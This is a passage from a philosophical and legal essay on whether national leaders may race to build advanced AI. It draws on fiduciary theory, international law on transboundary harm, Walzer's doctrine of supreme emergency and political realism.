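A leader who is a trustee for citizens may also be a trustee for outsiders. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2011), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued that governments hold power in trust for humanity as well as for their citizens, and so should take outsiders into account whenever a national policy may affect them, even if no treaty says so. In the version published in 2013, he compared the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from other properties by rivers or deserts, and said a state today is more like the owner of a small flat in a crowded tower block.

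Benvenisti's theory is mainly about consulting the people a decision would affect, much as people who live in flats can decorate as they please but should talk to the neighbours before knocking down a wall. In his contribution to the *AJIL Symposium* (2013) on Opinio Juris, a blog about international law, he relied on letting affected people speak and making decision-makers answer to them, which he expected to produce better-informed and fairer decisions. A response on the same blog, *Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here* (2013), likened this to the environmental impact statements that American agencies must already write.

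Under Benvenisti's theory, a government that wanted to relax AI safety rules to help its companies catch up would first have to publish an assessment of the danger to people abroad, invite foreign governments and citizens to respond, weigh their responses and explain its decision. Outsiders would not get a veto, which makes the theory easier to accept but also means that a government could consult them and still choose to race.

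Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent present a more demanding theory in *Fiduciaries of Humanity*. They argue that states have authority only if they meet certain duties, above all a duty to secure equal freedom for the people subject to their power. *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016) restates their test of legitimacy, which is that it must always be possible to interpret a state's actions as taken on behalf of "every agent subject to the state's power".

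That phrase most obviously describes people inside the state's territory. Extending it to AI requires the claim that people abroad are also subject to a state's power when their survival depends on how well it supervises its laboratories. This claim seems reasonable. If it is right, racing to dominate other countries would fail the test, because nobody can plausibly dominate people on their behalf. Racing to stop a reckless government from losing control of its AI might pass.

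Criddle and Fox-Decent also describe how human rights courts usually judge a government. If the court finds that the government has infringed a right, the government must show that it was pursuing a public purpose, that the infringement was proportionate and that it tried to keep the effects small. Under this test, a president who waived safety tests to gain three months on China would have to explain why those three months mattered so much, and why offering to slow down together would not have served as well. The burden of proof would be on the president, whereas a Benvenisti-style hearing might only require the president to hear objections and reply.

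Leib and Galoob (2016), in *Fiduciary Political Theory*, doubt that international law has anything to do with trusteeship, because it regulates how states behave, while the law of trusts also regulates how trustees deliberate. Criddle and Fox-Decent answer with cases about deportation. In *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005), a United Nations committee held that a state can break the convention against torture by deporting someone in reckless disregard of a serious threat, even if nobody goes on to torture that person. This is a good reply, and it is also useful for thinking about AI, because it shows that imposing a risk can be a wrong in itself under international law. A government that recklessly endangers someone therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that no harm resulted.

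A more basic objection is that nobody can be a trustee for two groups whose interests conflict. A solicitor should not act for both the buyer and the seller of a house, because a higher price helps the seller and hurts the buyer. A leader who is a trustee for both citizens and humanity might serve neither, and could excuse any failure towards one by citing a duty to the other.

The usual reply is that a leader's duties to outsiders limit what the leader may do for citizens, but do not make the leader the outsiders' representative. Similarly, defence lawyers must do their best for the accused without lying to the judge, but they do not work for the judge. On Goodin's view, the two duties can hardly conflict at a fundamental level, because a leader's duty to citizens derives from the general duty to everyone.

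I find this reply convincing for a duty not to endanger people, because a leader can fulfil that duty without deciding how much a foreigner's interests count.

It is weaker when applied to Benvenisti's duty to weigh foreign interests, because a leader has to know how much weight to give citizens and outsiders, and the idea of trusteeship provides no way to set those weights. In an AI race, the interests of citizens and outsiders also overlap more than those of a buyer and a seller, since neither group would survive the worst outcome. Their interests conflict mainly over who gets the benefits and how much danger those benefits justify.

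### When it is wrong to put other people at risk

No government could avoid every risk to foreigners. Airliners occasionally crash on villages in countries they are only flying over, but few people think international flights are wrong. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, whether the people exposed have accepted the risk, what they get in return and whether anyone could compensate them.

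Flights are acceptable mainly because the chance that one will kill a particular villager is minute. Estimates for AI are far higher, though much less reliable. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), by the legal scholars Martin and Kelly, cites a 2022 survey in which many respondents put the risk that AGI would threaten humanity's existence as high as 10 per cent. If that figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be one in 10,000. The international standard in Linda Keen's dispute over the Chalk River reactor was about one in a million, and a reactor accident cannot kill everyone. But a leader is responsible only for the danger that racing adds, which a survey of the total risk cannot measure.

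Multiplying a disaster's probability by the number of deaths does not fully capture its severity. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and airlines fix it, so later passengers are safer. Nobody could learn from an extinction, and future generations would never exist. A government that accepts many small, separate risks can expect to correct its mistakes, but it might not be able to correct even one mistake with superintelligence.

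An AI race does worst on consent. A country under a flight path has usually agreed to let foreign airlines cross it, and its citizens can complain to their own government. Most of the world's people have had no comparable say over the most advanced AI. People don't consent to an AI race by using a chatbot, any more than they consent to a war over oil by buying petrol.

A leader might answer that outsiders would agree if asked. People in a country that relies on American protection could reasonably prefer a risky American lead to a Chinese one. People in a country with no stake in the rivalry have less reason to agree, and people in China have good reason to refuse. A leader who appeals to hypothetical consent therefore needs to say whose consent they mean, and actually asking those people would be better.

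Drivers are allowed to endanger each other because nearly everyone gains from being able to travel by road, including most of the people put at risk. Road users are thus a mutual-benefit society in Goodin's sense, and outsiders belong to such a society only if they actually receive some of the benefit. Suppose winning the AI race would make citizens' lives 50 per cent better and outsiders' lives only 1 per cent better. By the pension trustee's formula, a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of ruin would then be good on average for the citizens who chose it and bad for outsiders.

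Leaders can partly address this by promising to share medicines, technology or income from AI, and a country that did so generously would have a better claim to be acting for the common good. They cannot share military superiority, because it depends on other countries not having it. Outsiders whom the winner would dominate could end up worse off, in which case no risk would be worth taking for them.

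Compensation works for limited harms. If an AI agent damages a foreign company's computers, the developer can pay for repairs. After a global disaster, there might be no one left to pay or be paid. A government could instead compensate people in advance for exposing them to the risk, for example by funding their countries' defences against cyberattacks. But this would fulfil its obligation to them only if they were free to refuse the money and avoid the danger.

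The best argument for racing despite all this is self-defence. Someone under attack may use force against the attacker, even at some risk to bystanders, but may not throw a grenade into a crowd. Most outsiders in an AI race are bystanders. A threatened country could therefore justify exposing them to some danger if the danger was proportionate to the threat and no safer defence would work.

### Whether a rival's plans excuse the risk

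A second dangerous AI project usually adds to the risk created by the first. Leaders often say that restraint would be pointless because a rival would create the same risk anyway, but taken literally, this is usually false. Suppose the rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If a second country starts a project with the same chance, and the two are independent, the total chance of disaster rises to 19 per cent. If competition makes both countries hurry, so that each project has a 15 per cent chance, the total rises to 28 per cent.

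The excuse becomes a good argument if the leader's project would *replace* the rival's. Suppose a more careful country's project had a 5 per cent chance of disaster and, by finishing first, would prevent the rival from finishing. Outsiders would then face a 5 per cent risk instead of 10 per cent, and they would have reason to hope that the careful country won. But the leader would have to explain how finishing first would stop the rival. Stopping it might take a treaty, sabotage or war, each of which has its own risks for outsiders.

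In some cases, one country's choice might make no difference. Two factories on a river might each discharge enough poison to kill all the fish, so that each owner can truthfully say the fish would have died anyway. If this excused both of them, a village downstream would have lost its fishery without anyone having wronged it. So the excuse cannot be complete, though it does affect what the owners should do. If only one factory closes, its workers lose their jobs and the village gains nothing, so the village needs both owners to stop.

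In an AI race, too, even where outsiders have little claim to unilateral restraint, they can demand that the leader try to reach an agreement, because the rival's behaviour may depend on what the leader offers. Each government can cite the other's plans to justify racing, but its own plans may be part of the reason the other is racing. A leader who has never proposed a verifiable slowdown does not know that the rival would refuse one.

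### What international law already requires

International law has long dealt with dangers that cross borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an international tribunal held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, which the United States could supply because the damage had already happened. Nobody can supply such evidence about an AI disaster in time to prevent it.

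Later decisions put more emphasis on prevention. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, held in 2010 that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. Under this standard, known as due diligence, a state must make a proper effort but does not break the law merely because the effort fails. The duty resembles the trustee's duty of care, except that the state owes it to its neighbours.

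Due diligence also covers the conduct of private companies, which would include AI developers. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other warships for the Confederacy. In 1872 a tribunal in Geneva found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence in stopping them and ordered it to pay the United States $15.5 million. An American president who said that the government had no responsibility for what AI companies do would be rejecting the argument the United States made in that case.

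The ICJ applied these rules to a global danger in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that all states contribute to the risk, though to very different degrees, and that the duty to prevent harm applies to all of them. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, and so excludes climate change, which results from everyone's emissions. This counts against the excuse that a rival would do it anyway, at least for harms that build up gradually. The analogy with AI is imperfect, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the damage, while a single uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

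The court also said that due diligence requires states to take appropriate measures, including precautionary ones, in light of scientific information and international standards. They must assess risks and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states, and more capable states must do more. Applied to AI, these duties would require governments to assess the danger of powerful systems before companies build them and to warn other countries about serious failures. The United States would have especially demanding duties because it has so much of the world's computing power and expertise.

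The judges set a stringent standard for climate change partly because its risks are "indisputably established". The risk of losing control of superintelligence is not established to that degree, so a court could accept that due diligence applies to AI and still give governments more freedom. A government could also argue that because the opinion concerns the environment, it does not cover an AI that attacks hospitals or power stations. But the older principle that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used against other states is broader.

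The court also held that states have a duty under customary law to cooperate in protecting the environment, because separate efforts may achieve little. In *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) argue for a much wider duty to cooperate on any matter of common concern, even without a treaty. They find examples in the law of oceans, rivers, pollution and international security. The book's index lists cybercrime and outer space but not artificial intelligence, so applying the theory to an AI race extends their argument. If the extension is right, a leader would have a duty to negotiate but could still refuse a bad deal.

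The climate opinion contains the words "trustees of humanity". In *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), Benvenisti argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects, including its rejection of a purely domestic view of what states are responsible for. It does give the theory some support, but the trustees it refers to are "present generations", not governments, and their duty is to preserve decent living conditions for people in the future. The court added that fairness between generations guides how judges interpret existing law but cannot replace it.

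Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the most direct legal argument about AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not postpone action against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law and that it extends beyond the environment to threats to human existence. They also draw on the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. They conclude that these rules together oblige states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

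Their conclusion about the right to life is easier to defend. Courts already require governments to protect people from some dangers that private companies create, and extinction would violate everyone's right to life. The claim about the precautionary principle is more contested. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about its exact content, and its best-established uses are environmental. Martin and Kelly write that the principle is "surely applicable" to AGI, but the climate opinion they offer as support does not discuss AI.

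Precaution can also favour racing. A government that fears conquest by an AI-armed rival could call that a serious and irreversible harm too, and argue that uncertainty is no reason to delay its defences. The precautionary principle does not settle which danger should come first, but it does rule out ignoring the danger of losing control of AI just because nobody has proved it.

It is also uncertain whether the right to life protects people abroad. According to Jamali's *Caution and Silence*, the ICJ avoided saying whether states' human rights duties extend beyond their borders. This gap matters less for extinction than for other harms, because any rules the United States must adopt to protect Americans from extinction would also protect Nigerians. But a government could meet a duty to regulate while racing, for example by imposing strict safety tests and doubling its spending on computing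 power. So even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the law would restrict how a country races more than it would forbid racing.

No court has applied any of these rules to the risk of losing control of AI. The duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders, the due diligence standard and the duty to cooperate in protecting the environment are settled law. The argument for a duty to regulate superintelligence, or to negotiate over an AI race, relies on analogy with them. An outsider would also struggle to find a court to test that argument. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* notes that the judges unanimously treated the climate duties as owed to the international community as a whole, which could let a country complain before it had suffered any special damage. But advisory opinions are not binding, and the ICJ can hear a dispute between states only if both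 have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

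## Philosophical argument: dirty hands and supreme emergency

A leader might accept strict duties to outsiders and still believe the country cannot survive unless the government breaks them. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, in which a leader does what is right for the community by doing something that remains morally wrong. If an AI race is a case like this, racing could wrong the rest of the world and still be what a leader ought to do.

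### The ward boss and the captured rebel

In *Political Action* (1973), the American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern form with two stories. In one, a good candidate is fighting an important election. To win, he must promise four years of school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss, a local organiser who controls votes. The candidate hates the idea. He knows that some supporters back him because they think he would never make such a deal, and he suspects that his own ambition makes it tempting. Walzer hopes he will overcome his scruples and accept, but also wants the person who makes the deal to be someone who has those scruples.

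In the other story, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war and flies out to negotiate. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong and said so angrily throughout the campaign. He orders the man tortured anyway, to save the people in the buildings.

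Walzer thinks this politician did the right thing and is also guilty of a moral crime. By guilt he means more than sadness. A soldier may feel sad about killing in a just war without having done wrong, but the politician has broken a moral rule that still applies. His willingness to admit this and accept punishment for it shows that he takes the rule seriously. Walzer worries that officials who break moral rules for reasons of state rarely face a court, and that the successful ones may become heroes.

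A leader who races to build AI is even less likely to be punished. If the race succeeds, citizens will probably celebrate, and if it ends in loss of control, there may be nobody left to hold a trial. Walzer denies that a good outcome erases the wrong, since "history has no powers of absolution". If a leader took a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and the disaster didn't happen, that luck would not make the decision right.

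### How Walzer narrowed the licence

Walzer's 1973 paper seems to excuse a great deal, since the stakes in school contracts are far lower than national survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, by the Australian philosopher C.A.J. Coady, traces how Walzer later set a stricter standard. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer let governments override the deepest rules of war only in a supreme emergency, an imminent threat to a community's survival. By 2004, in a passage the entry quotes, he ruled out dirty hands when the danger was "anything less than communal death".

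Walzer's test case is the British bombing of German cities. Late in 1940, Bomber Command began aiming at city centres, and by early 1942 its orders were to target residential districts rather than dockyards and factories. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. After the fall of France, bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, but a 1941 study found that of the planes that managed to attack their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Walzer thinks British leaders could rightly choose to bomb cities from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, because a Nazi victory would have been so terrible and looked so close. He describes their choice as betting a definite crime against an immeasurable evil.

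This justification no longer applied once Britain had other ways to win. In July 1942, Winston Churchill himself said that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had provided them. The raids grew heavier anyway, and most of the victims died after that date. Walzer condemns the later raids, including the one on Dresden in 1945, because by then they could only bring victory sooner or with fewer losses.

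Walzer also thinks that Churchill had pleaded emergency before Britain faced one. In April 1940, before the fall of France, Britain mined the waters of neutral Norway to stop iron ore from reaching Germany. German agents had picked up months of British discussion about the plan, and Germany invaded Norway the next day. Norwegians suffered the consequences, though they had had no part in the war.

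### Whether one act can be right and wrong

The philosopher Kai Nielsen called Walzer's idea "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". In Nielsen's view, a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser one. A leader who does so has acted rightly and is not guilty, even if they feel guilty.

Walzer had already answered a similar view in 1973 with the example of a firing squad. Organisers sometimes load a few rifles with blanks so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If a soldier thinks the execution is just, the trick spares him some needless pain. But if he thinks the prisoner is innocent, takes part for some overriding reason and still finds the trick comforting, he cannot have taken the prisoner's innocence very seriously. Walzer concludes that real guilt depends on what people believe they have done. A leader who accepted Nielsen's account would gradually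 stop feeling guilty and lose a reason to hesitate next time.

This reply shows that feeling guilty is useful but doesn't prove that the leader is guilty. It seems better to separate what the leader should do from what the victims can claim afterwards. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to stay alive, and should then pay for the window. Walzer mentions a similar suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick, that breaking a rule for good reasons may leave a "duty to make reparations". This distinction removes most of the paradox, and Nielsen could probably accept what remains. A leader who raced out of real necessity would still owe outsiders an explanation, a share of the benefits and an end to the race as soon as it is safe.

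Absolutists think the leader should never do the wrong thing. Primoratz explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists treat the protection of civilians as absolute, while others allow exceptions in the most extreme circumstances. An absolutist would have had Britain risk defeat rather than bomb families in their homes. Walzer thinks that people who say this have refused to imagine what defeat would mean.

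Absolutists can answer that Walzer's side relies on unrealistic scenarios. The philosopher Henry Shue once accepted that torture might be permissible in extreme cases, but later decided that ticking-bomb stories belonged to "dreamland" and distracted people from judging torture as it really happens. The usual AI scenario has a similar weakness. It assumes that the rival is months from superintelligence, will be able to control it and will use it for conquest. A real president would have to rely on intelligence estimates for each point and could be wrong about all three.

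An absolute ban on killing the innocent would not settle whether a leader may race to build advanced AI, because absolutists usually treat intended killing more strictly than accidental killing, and a leader who races does not intend anyone's death. The main moral objections to racing are that the risk is large and that most of the people exposed to it never agreed to it.

A compromise called threshold deontology holds that moral rules apply until breaking them would prevent enough harm. Torture might then be permissible to save a city, but not to save one person. Coady points out that this also removes the guilt, because breaking a rule is simply right once the threshold is met. Leaders may find this easier to use than Walzer's paradox, but they would have to know where the threshold lies. It presumably rises with the harm the act might do, so it would be extremely high for an act that endangered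 eight billion people.

### Whose emergencies count

Coady also objects that Walzer favours states. Walzer allowed the British government to argue that it had no alternative to killing civilians, but dismissed the same argument from stateless groups as a pretence. He later conceded that terrorism might be justified if a group faced genocide. As Coady observes, a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British, so Walzer's test is still stricter for stateless groups than it was for Britain.

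Coady thinks Walzer also blurs the difference between a community's life and its way of life. A foreign occupation can restrict speech and religion and turn people into second-class citizens in their own country. But communities have coped with occupation, and some have flourished under it. It is far from obvious that preventing occupation would justify slaughtering innocent people.

*Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011) defends Walzer against several critics. Lund finds the doctrine morally troubling but thinks it is tightly limited and fits the value Walzer places on political communities. Even so, a fair rule has to be open to everyone who meets its conditions, and *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the possibility that a country's enemies could invoke the doctrine too. If an American president may endanger the world because China might dominate the United States,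 China's leader can make the same argument about the United States, and the doctrine would permit both sides to race.

Countries without an AI industry could also appeal to the supreme emergency exemption. If the race threatened their people with extinction through no choice of their own, Walzer's reasoning about communal death might allow them to sabotage American and Chinese data centres. A president who finds such sabotage outrageous should be cautious about claiming the exemption.

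Coady also objects to Walzer's appeal to the special duties of political office. He argues that in an emergency, general morality normally overrides the duties of a role. For example, a counsellor at the University of California, Berkeley, learned that a client planned to kill his former girlfriend, Tatiana Tarasoff. The counsellor broke confidentiality and told the police, who investigated but took no further action. After the client killed her, a court held that the counsellor should also have warned Tarasoff or her family. In Walzer's emergencies, by contrast, a leader's duty to one community overrides the general duty not to kill the innocent.

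### Public office and shared guilt

In "Ruthlessness in Public Life" (1978), Thomas Nagel argues that public office has a more modest effect on what a person may and must do. He thinks officials should care more about overall results than private people do and be stricter about not favouring friends and relatives. In return, they may tax people and use force. But these permissions come from the moral case for having the institution, so they do not cover everything that would be useful to it.

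Nagel also worried that public office dulls the conscience. Officials feel that they are acting for the state, and they share each decision with many others, so none of them feels personally responsible. An AI race spreads responsibility even further, among presidents, agencies, company executives, engineers and investors, so each can believe that someone else is responsible for the harm.

Bernard Williams argued in "Politics and Moral Character" (1978) that politicians who are reluctant to do wrong when it is necessary are the most likely to refrain when it is unnecessary. On this view, citizens should prefer a leader who keeps looking for a way out of an AI race to one who enjoys the race.

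The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that citizens share the guilt, because democratic leaders who dirty their hands act with the people's consent, "not only in our name but on our principles". Coady replies that citizens hold many different principles, and that choosing someone for a job does not authorise every method of doing it. A company that hires a debt collector, for example, has not agreed to torture. Leaders may also break the promises that got them elected.

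Coady seems right about AI, at least where governments keep the dangers secret. Voters who understood the risk and chose a leader who promised to race would share the blame, but people who opposed racing or never heard about the risk would not. They might still have to help repair the harm. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze argues that even citizens who opposed a dirty-handed decision should contribute to compensating its victims, perhaps through higher taxes. An American who had campaigned against the race might therefore owe outsiders part of what the United States gained by winning it.

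### Whether an AI race is a supreme emergency

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating a rival's superintelligence as a threat to national survival. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that once AI could do AI research, it might compress a decade of progress into a year or less, which could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

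Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when stealth aircraft, guided weapons and better sensors helped it destroy much of a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thought such a lead might even let one side find and disable the other's nuclear weapons. A dictator with that much power could also use AI to watch every citizen, and could replace soldiers and police with robots that never refuse an order, which would remove the threat of the coups and uprisings that have ended many tyrannies.

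The risk of permanent tyranny is the strongest argument that the community's survival is at stake. Coady's examples of people coping with occupation are less reassuring if the occupation can never end. But most of what a country might lose in an AI race would not threaten its survival. When German troops invaded neutral Belgium in August 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg admitted that this was wrong, pleaded necessity and promised to make amends after the war. Walzer replies that Germany was fighting for things like Alsace-Lorraine and its African colonies, and that invading Belgium only improved its chances. An American leader would similarly need evidence that China would use superintelligence to subjugate Americans, not just that China would become richer and more influential.

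It is harder to show that the threat is *imminent*. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. His supporters can argue that a threat is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is near, even if the attack is not, because nobody could organise a defence after a rival had superintelligence. This argument is reasonable, since Britain could not have waited until German tanks reached London. But it is easy to abuse, because nearly any government can claim that its last chance is near. Churchill made this kind of mistake over Norway.

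It is also odd for the United States to claim a supreme emergency, since by Parrack's estimates it is ahead, whereas Britain in 1940 was losing. A country that had fallen far behind could more plausibly claim one, but racing would be less likely to save it.

Racing must also be *necessary*. American officials defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as a way to avoid an invasion that would have killed far more people. Walzer answers that the Americans themselves were threatening the invasion, because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and so they should have tried negotiation first. An American president would be in a similar position if China were speeding up partly because the United States is. Washington and Beijing agreed only in September 2026 to hold talks on superintelligence, so neither can yet say that diplomacy has failed. A president would also have to show that better laboratory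 security and stronger defences against AI-enabled attack would not be enough.

Finally, racing must be *likely to work*. The country has to gain a lead, keep its rival from stealing it and turn it into protection before anyone loses control of the AI. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that they were practically handing their secrets to China. If he was right, racing without first securing the laboratories could speed up both countries and leave the United States no further ahead. Walzer does not say how likely success must be, but he expects leaders to study the case closely, take the best advice available and look for alternatives.

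If all four conditions held, Walzer's view would require a leader to race, not merely permit it, because he thinks that protecting the community is the first task of political leaders. The leader would still wrong outsiders by racing. This is probably the best philosophical argument that a leader's office can require racing. But the requirement would end with the supreme emergency, as Churchill's licence to bomb did in 1942.

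### When the wrong endangers the community itself

Unlike Britain's bombing of Germany, an AI race could destroy the country that the leader is trying to save. Walzer says that no government may "put the life of the community and all its members at risk" if any action, even an immoral one, would avoid or reduce the risk. Supporters of racing could quote this against restraint, but it can also be used against racing, because an AI that nobody can control endangers every member of the community. The principle therefore requires the same thing as the prudent trustee's duty, which is to take whichever course is safer for citizens. Walzer also wrote that the death of a community would be the greatest loss imaginable, "except for the destruction of humanity itself", and racing may make that greater loss more likely.

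In a similar comparison about nuclear weapons, McMahan (1986) describes how someone who thought Soviet domination less bad than nuclear war might prefer a policy that made domination more likely and war less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing would lower the chance that a rival dominates citizens by 10 percentage points and raise the chance that AI kills them by 4 points. Racing would then be better for them on average only if domination would destroy more than 40 per cent of the value of their lives. Many people would say that permanent tyranny is at least that bad.

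In this example, outsiders whom the rival would have left alone face the extra 4 points of risk and gain nothing. The problem of dirty hands arises only in cases like this, where racing makes citizens safer but puts other people in more danger. A leader would hardly need an excuse for racing if it lowered the danger for everyone, and could not excuse it by appealing to citizens' survival if it raised the danger for them too.

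The danger of domination also depends on how hard superintelligence is to control. A rival can use superintelligence to conquer other countries only if the rival can control it. If control is easy, racing is fairly safe and falling behind is frightening. If control is hard, racing is very dangerous, and a rival that finishes first may lose control too, which would be a disaster for everyone but not a conquest. Evidence that control is hard should therefore make leaders more afraid of racing and less afraid of conquest.

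Nuclear deterrence resembles an AI race more closely than the bombing of Germany does, because both could destroy the country they are meant to protect. Walzer thinks that threatening to kill millions of civilians is immoral, but that it is permissible for now because nothing else protects a country from a nuclear-armed enemy. He says that supreme emergency has become a permanent condition. But deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, whereas a government in an AI race has to build more powerful AI, and building it may itself cause the disaster.

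### Whether restraint can dirty a leader's hands

Restraint can also wrong people. According to *Seductions of Power*, many prominent writers on political ethics think it is irresponsible for a politician to refuse to use force when the situation requires it. A president who slowed AI development mainly to keep a clear conscience, while citizens bore the danger, would deserve the same criticism.

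If a leader agrees to a mutual slowdown, but the rival cheats and ends up controlling the leader's citizens, the rival is the main wrongdoer. The citizens could call their leader's decision unlucky if the leader had insisted on good inspections, but a betrayal if the leader had simply trusted the rival. Allies who had relied on the leader's promise of protection could say the same.

A harder case is a leader who expects restraint to make citizens less safe but chooses it anyway because racing would endanger billions of outsiders. This may well be the right choice, but citizens could still complain that their own protector had given up some of their safety for strangers. Philosophers disagree about whether such a leader has dirty hands. Walzer has said that a politician who refuses to torture the rebel fails in a duty to the people in the buildings but keeps clean hands. Others think that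 once a politician faces such a choice, every option violates something important.

A leader who holds back can at least say that someone else created the danger, but this defence is weaker for a leader than for a private person. A police officer who watches a robbery cannot excuse himself by saying that he didn't rob anyone, because he has a duty to protect people, and so does a leader. A leader who chooses restraint therefore has to do everything else that would protect citizens, such as securing laboratories, strengthening defences and staying able to respond if the rival cheats.

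### Leaving a race safely

Leaders often inherit a wrongful policy that they cannot safely end at once. Coady calls the ethics of this situation extrication morality, and he applied it to nuclear deterrence in *Escaping from the bomb*, a chapter first published in 1989. His simplest example is a politician who takes over an unjust war. If the army left immediately, innocent people might lose their only protection, and voters might bring back the party that started the war. The politician may therefore continue fighting for a time in order to end the war in a way that protects more people and will last.

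A leader who inherited an AI race could reason similarly. If the United States stopped all advanced work at once, its companies would still hold powerful models that thieves could copy, and China might speed up before anyone knew how to verify a deal. The leader could let some work continue while guarding the models, developing inspection methods, and negotiating. Coady also allows this reasoning for people trying to escape situations their own decisions created, so a leader who had started the race could use it too, but would bear more blame.

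Extrication is a weaker justification in an AI race than in a war. An army can hold its positions while diplomats talk, but companies that keep racing will have more powerful and possibly more dangerous AI every few months. The leader therefore has a better case for holding AI near its present level than for pushing ahead. One way to do this would be to cap computing power for research, with a cap like the one Parrack discusses.

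Coady also requires leaders to try to change the circumstances that trapped them. If they don't try, he thinks, their appeal to necessity should "ring hollow". The politician who ends the unjust war should remove the most belligerent officials and rethink the alliances that helped cause it. In an AI race, a leader could fund research into verification, stop relying mainly on advisers who profit from speed, and stop publicly promising total victory, which makes it harder for the rival to agree to anything.

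The leader should also announce in advance which conditions would end the race, and let a legislature or independent body judge whether they have been met. Otherwise a temporary policy can last indefinitely. Walzer wrote in 1977 that governments must look for ways to escape from nuclear deterrence, and even take risks to do so, but the nuclear powers still depend on it.

If China refused every workable offer, the leader could have good reason to stay in the race longer, provided the offers had been serious. An offer of permanent second place would not count as serious. The leader would also have to keep making offers, since a government that refuses a slowdown one year may accept it the next, after a change of leadership or a frightening accident.

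## Philosophical argument: political realism and prudence

Political realism is a family of views that put power, security and prudence, rather than general moral rules, at the centre of relations between states. Realists tend to be impatient with talk of guilt. The usual argument for racing is realist: no world government will rescue a country that falls behind, so each country has to protect itself.

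People use the word "realism" for at least three claims. The first is that morality does not apply between states. The second is that it does apply, but leaders must put national survival first. The third is that moral crusades do harm, so a leader's main virtue is prudence, the habit of weighing an action's likely consequences. A leader who accepted only the third claim might well refuse to race for advanced AI.

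### What the famous realists believed

The claim that morality does not apply between states is very old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* recounts how Athenian speakers in Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta put self-interest ahead of morality. *Why Morals Matter in Foreign Policy* (Nye 2020) sets out a modern argument for the claim, which starts from the premise that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. On this view, a state that must defend itself or perish has no real choice, so it makes no sense to ask whether its policy is ethical. For people who think this way, morality is "an unaffordable luxury" (Harries 2005).

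The best-known realists of the twentieth century did not go so far. The British historian E.H. Carr wrote *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) to attack the hope that law and goodwill could keep the peace, but he also thought pure realism failed because it gave people nothing to aim for and no basis for calling anything wrong. Arnold Wolfers's *Statesmanship and Moral Choice* (1949) notes Carr's observation that most people think states ought to act morally but expect different conduct from them than from individuals. Carr also argued that the countries that benefit most from the international order must make concessions if they want the others to tolerate it. That advice would be hard to reconcile with an attempt to dominate the world through AI.

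Hans Morgenthau, the German-born scholar who became the leading realist in the United States, believed that leaders should weigh morality, though he is easily misread as letting them ignore it. His textbook, *Politics Among Nations*, treated politics as a sphere separate from ethics and made "interest defined in terms of power" the main guide to it. But he also wrote that no civilisation could be satisfied with a dual morality, and that a leader should choose the least evil of the useful actions available. E-International Relations' *A Moral Vindication of Morgenthau's Classical Realism* (2015) quotes his remark that people "must be content with not being too evil".

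Morgenthau's idea of the national interest also included more than survival, as Beardsworth (2017) explains in *Towards a Critical Concept of the Statesperson*. He thought leaders had to pursue it in ways compatible with other nations' interests, and that more powerful countries had more responsibility for world order. He could therefore condemn both the appeasement of Hitler and the American war in Vietnam, which he saw as intolerance towards a movement for national self-determination.

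The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that groups were more selfish than the people in them. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he warned that patriotism turns the unselfishness of individuals into the selfishness of nations. An engineer who works through the night to help the United States win the AI race may be acting generously while serving a reckless project.

Nicholas Spykman, an American strategist, came much closer to putting survival above everything. In 1942 he wrote that leaders could care about justice, fairness and tolerance only as far as these did not interfere with the pursuit of power, which he equated with the struggle to survive. His rule would require a president to seek the largest possible AI lead unless the attempt made the country weaker.

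### Kennan's condition

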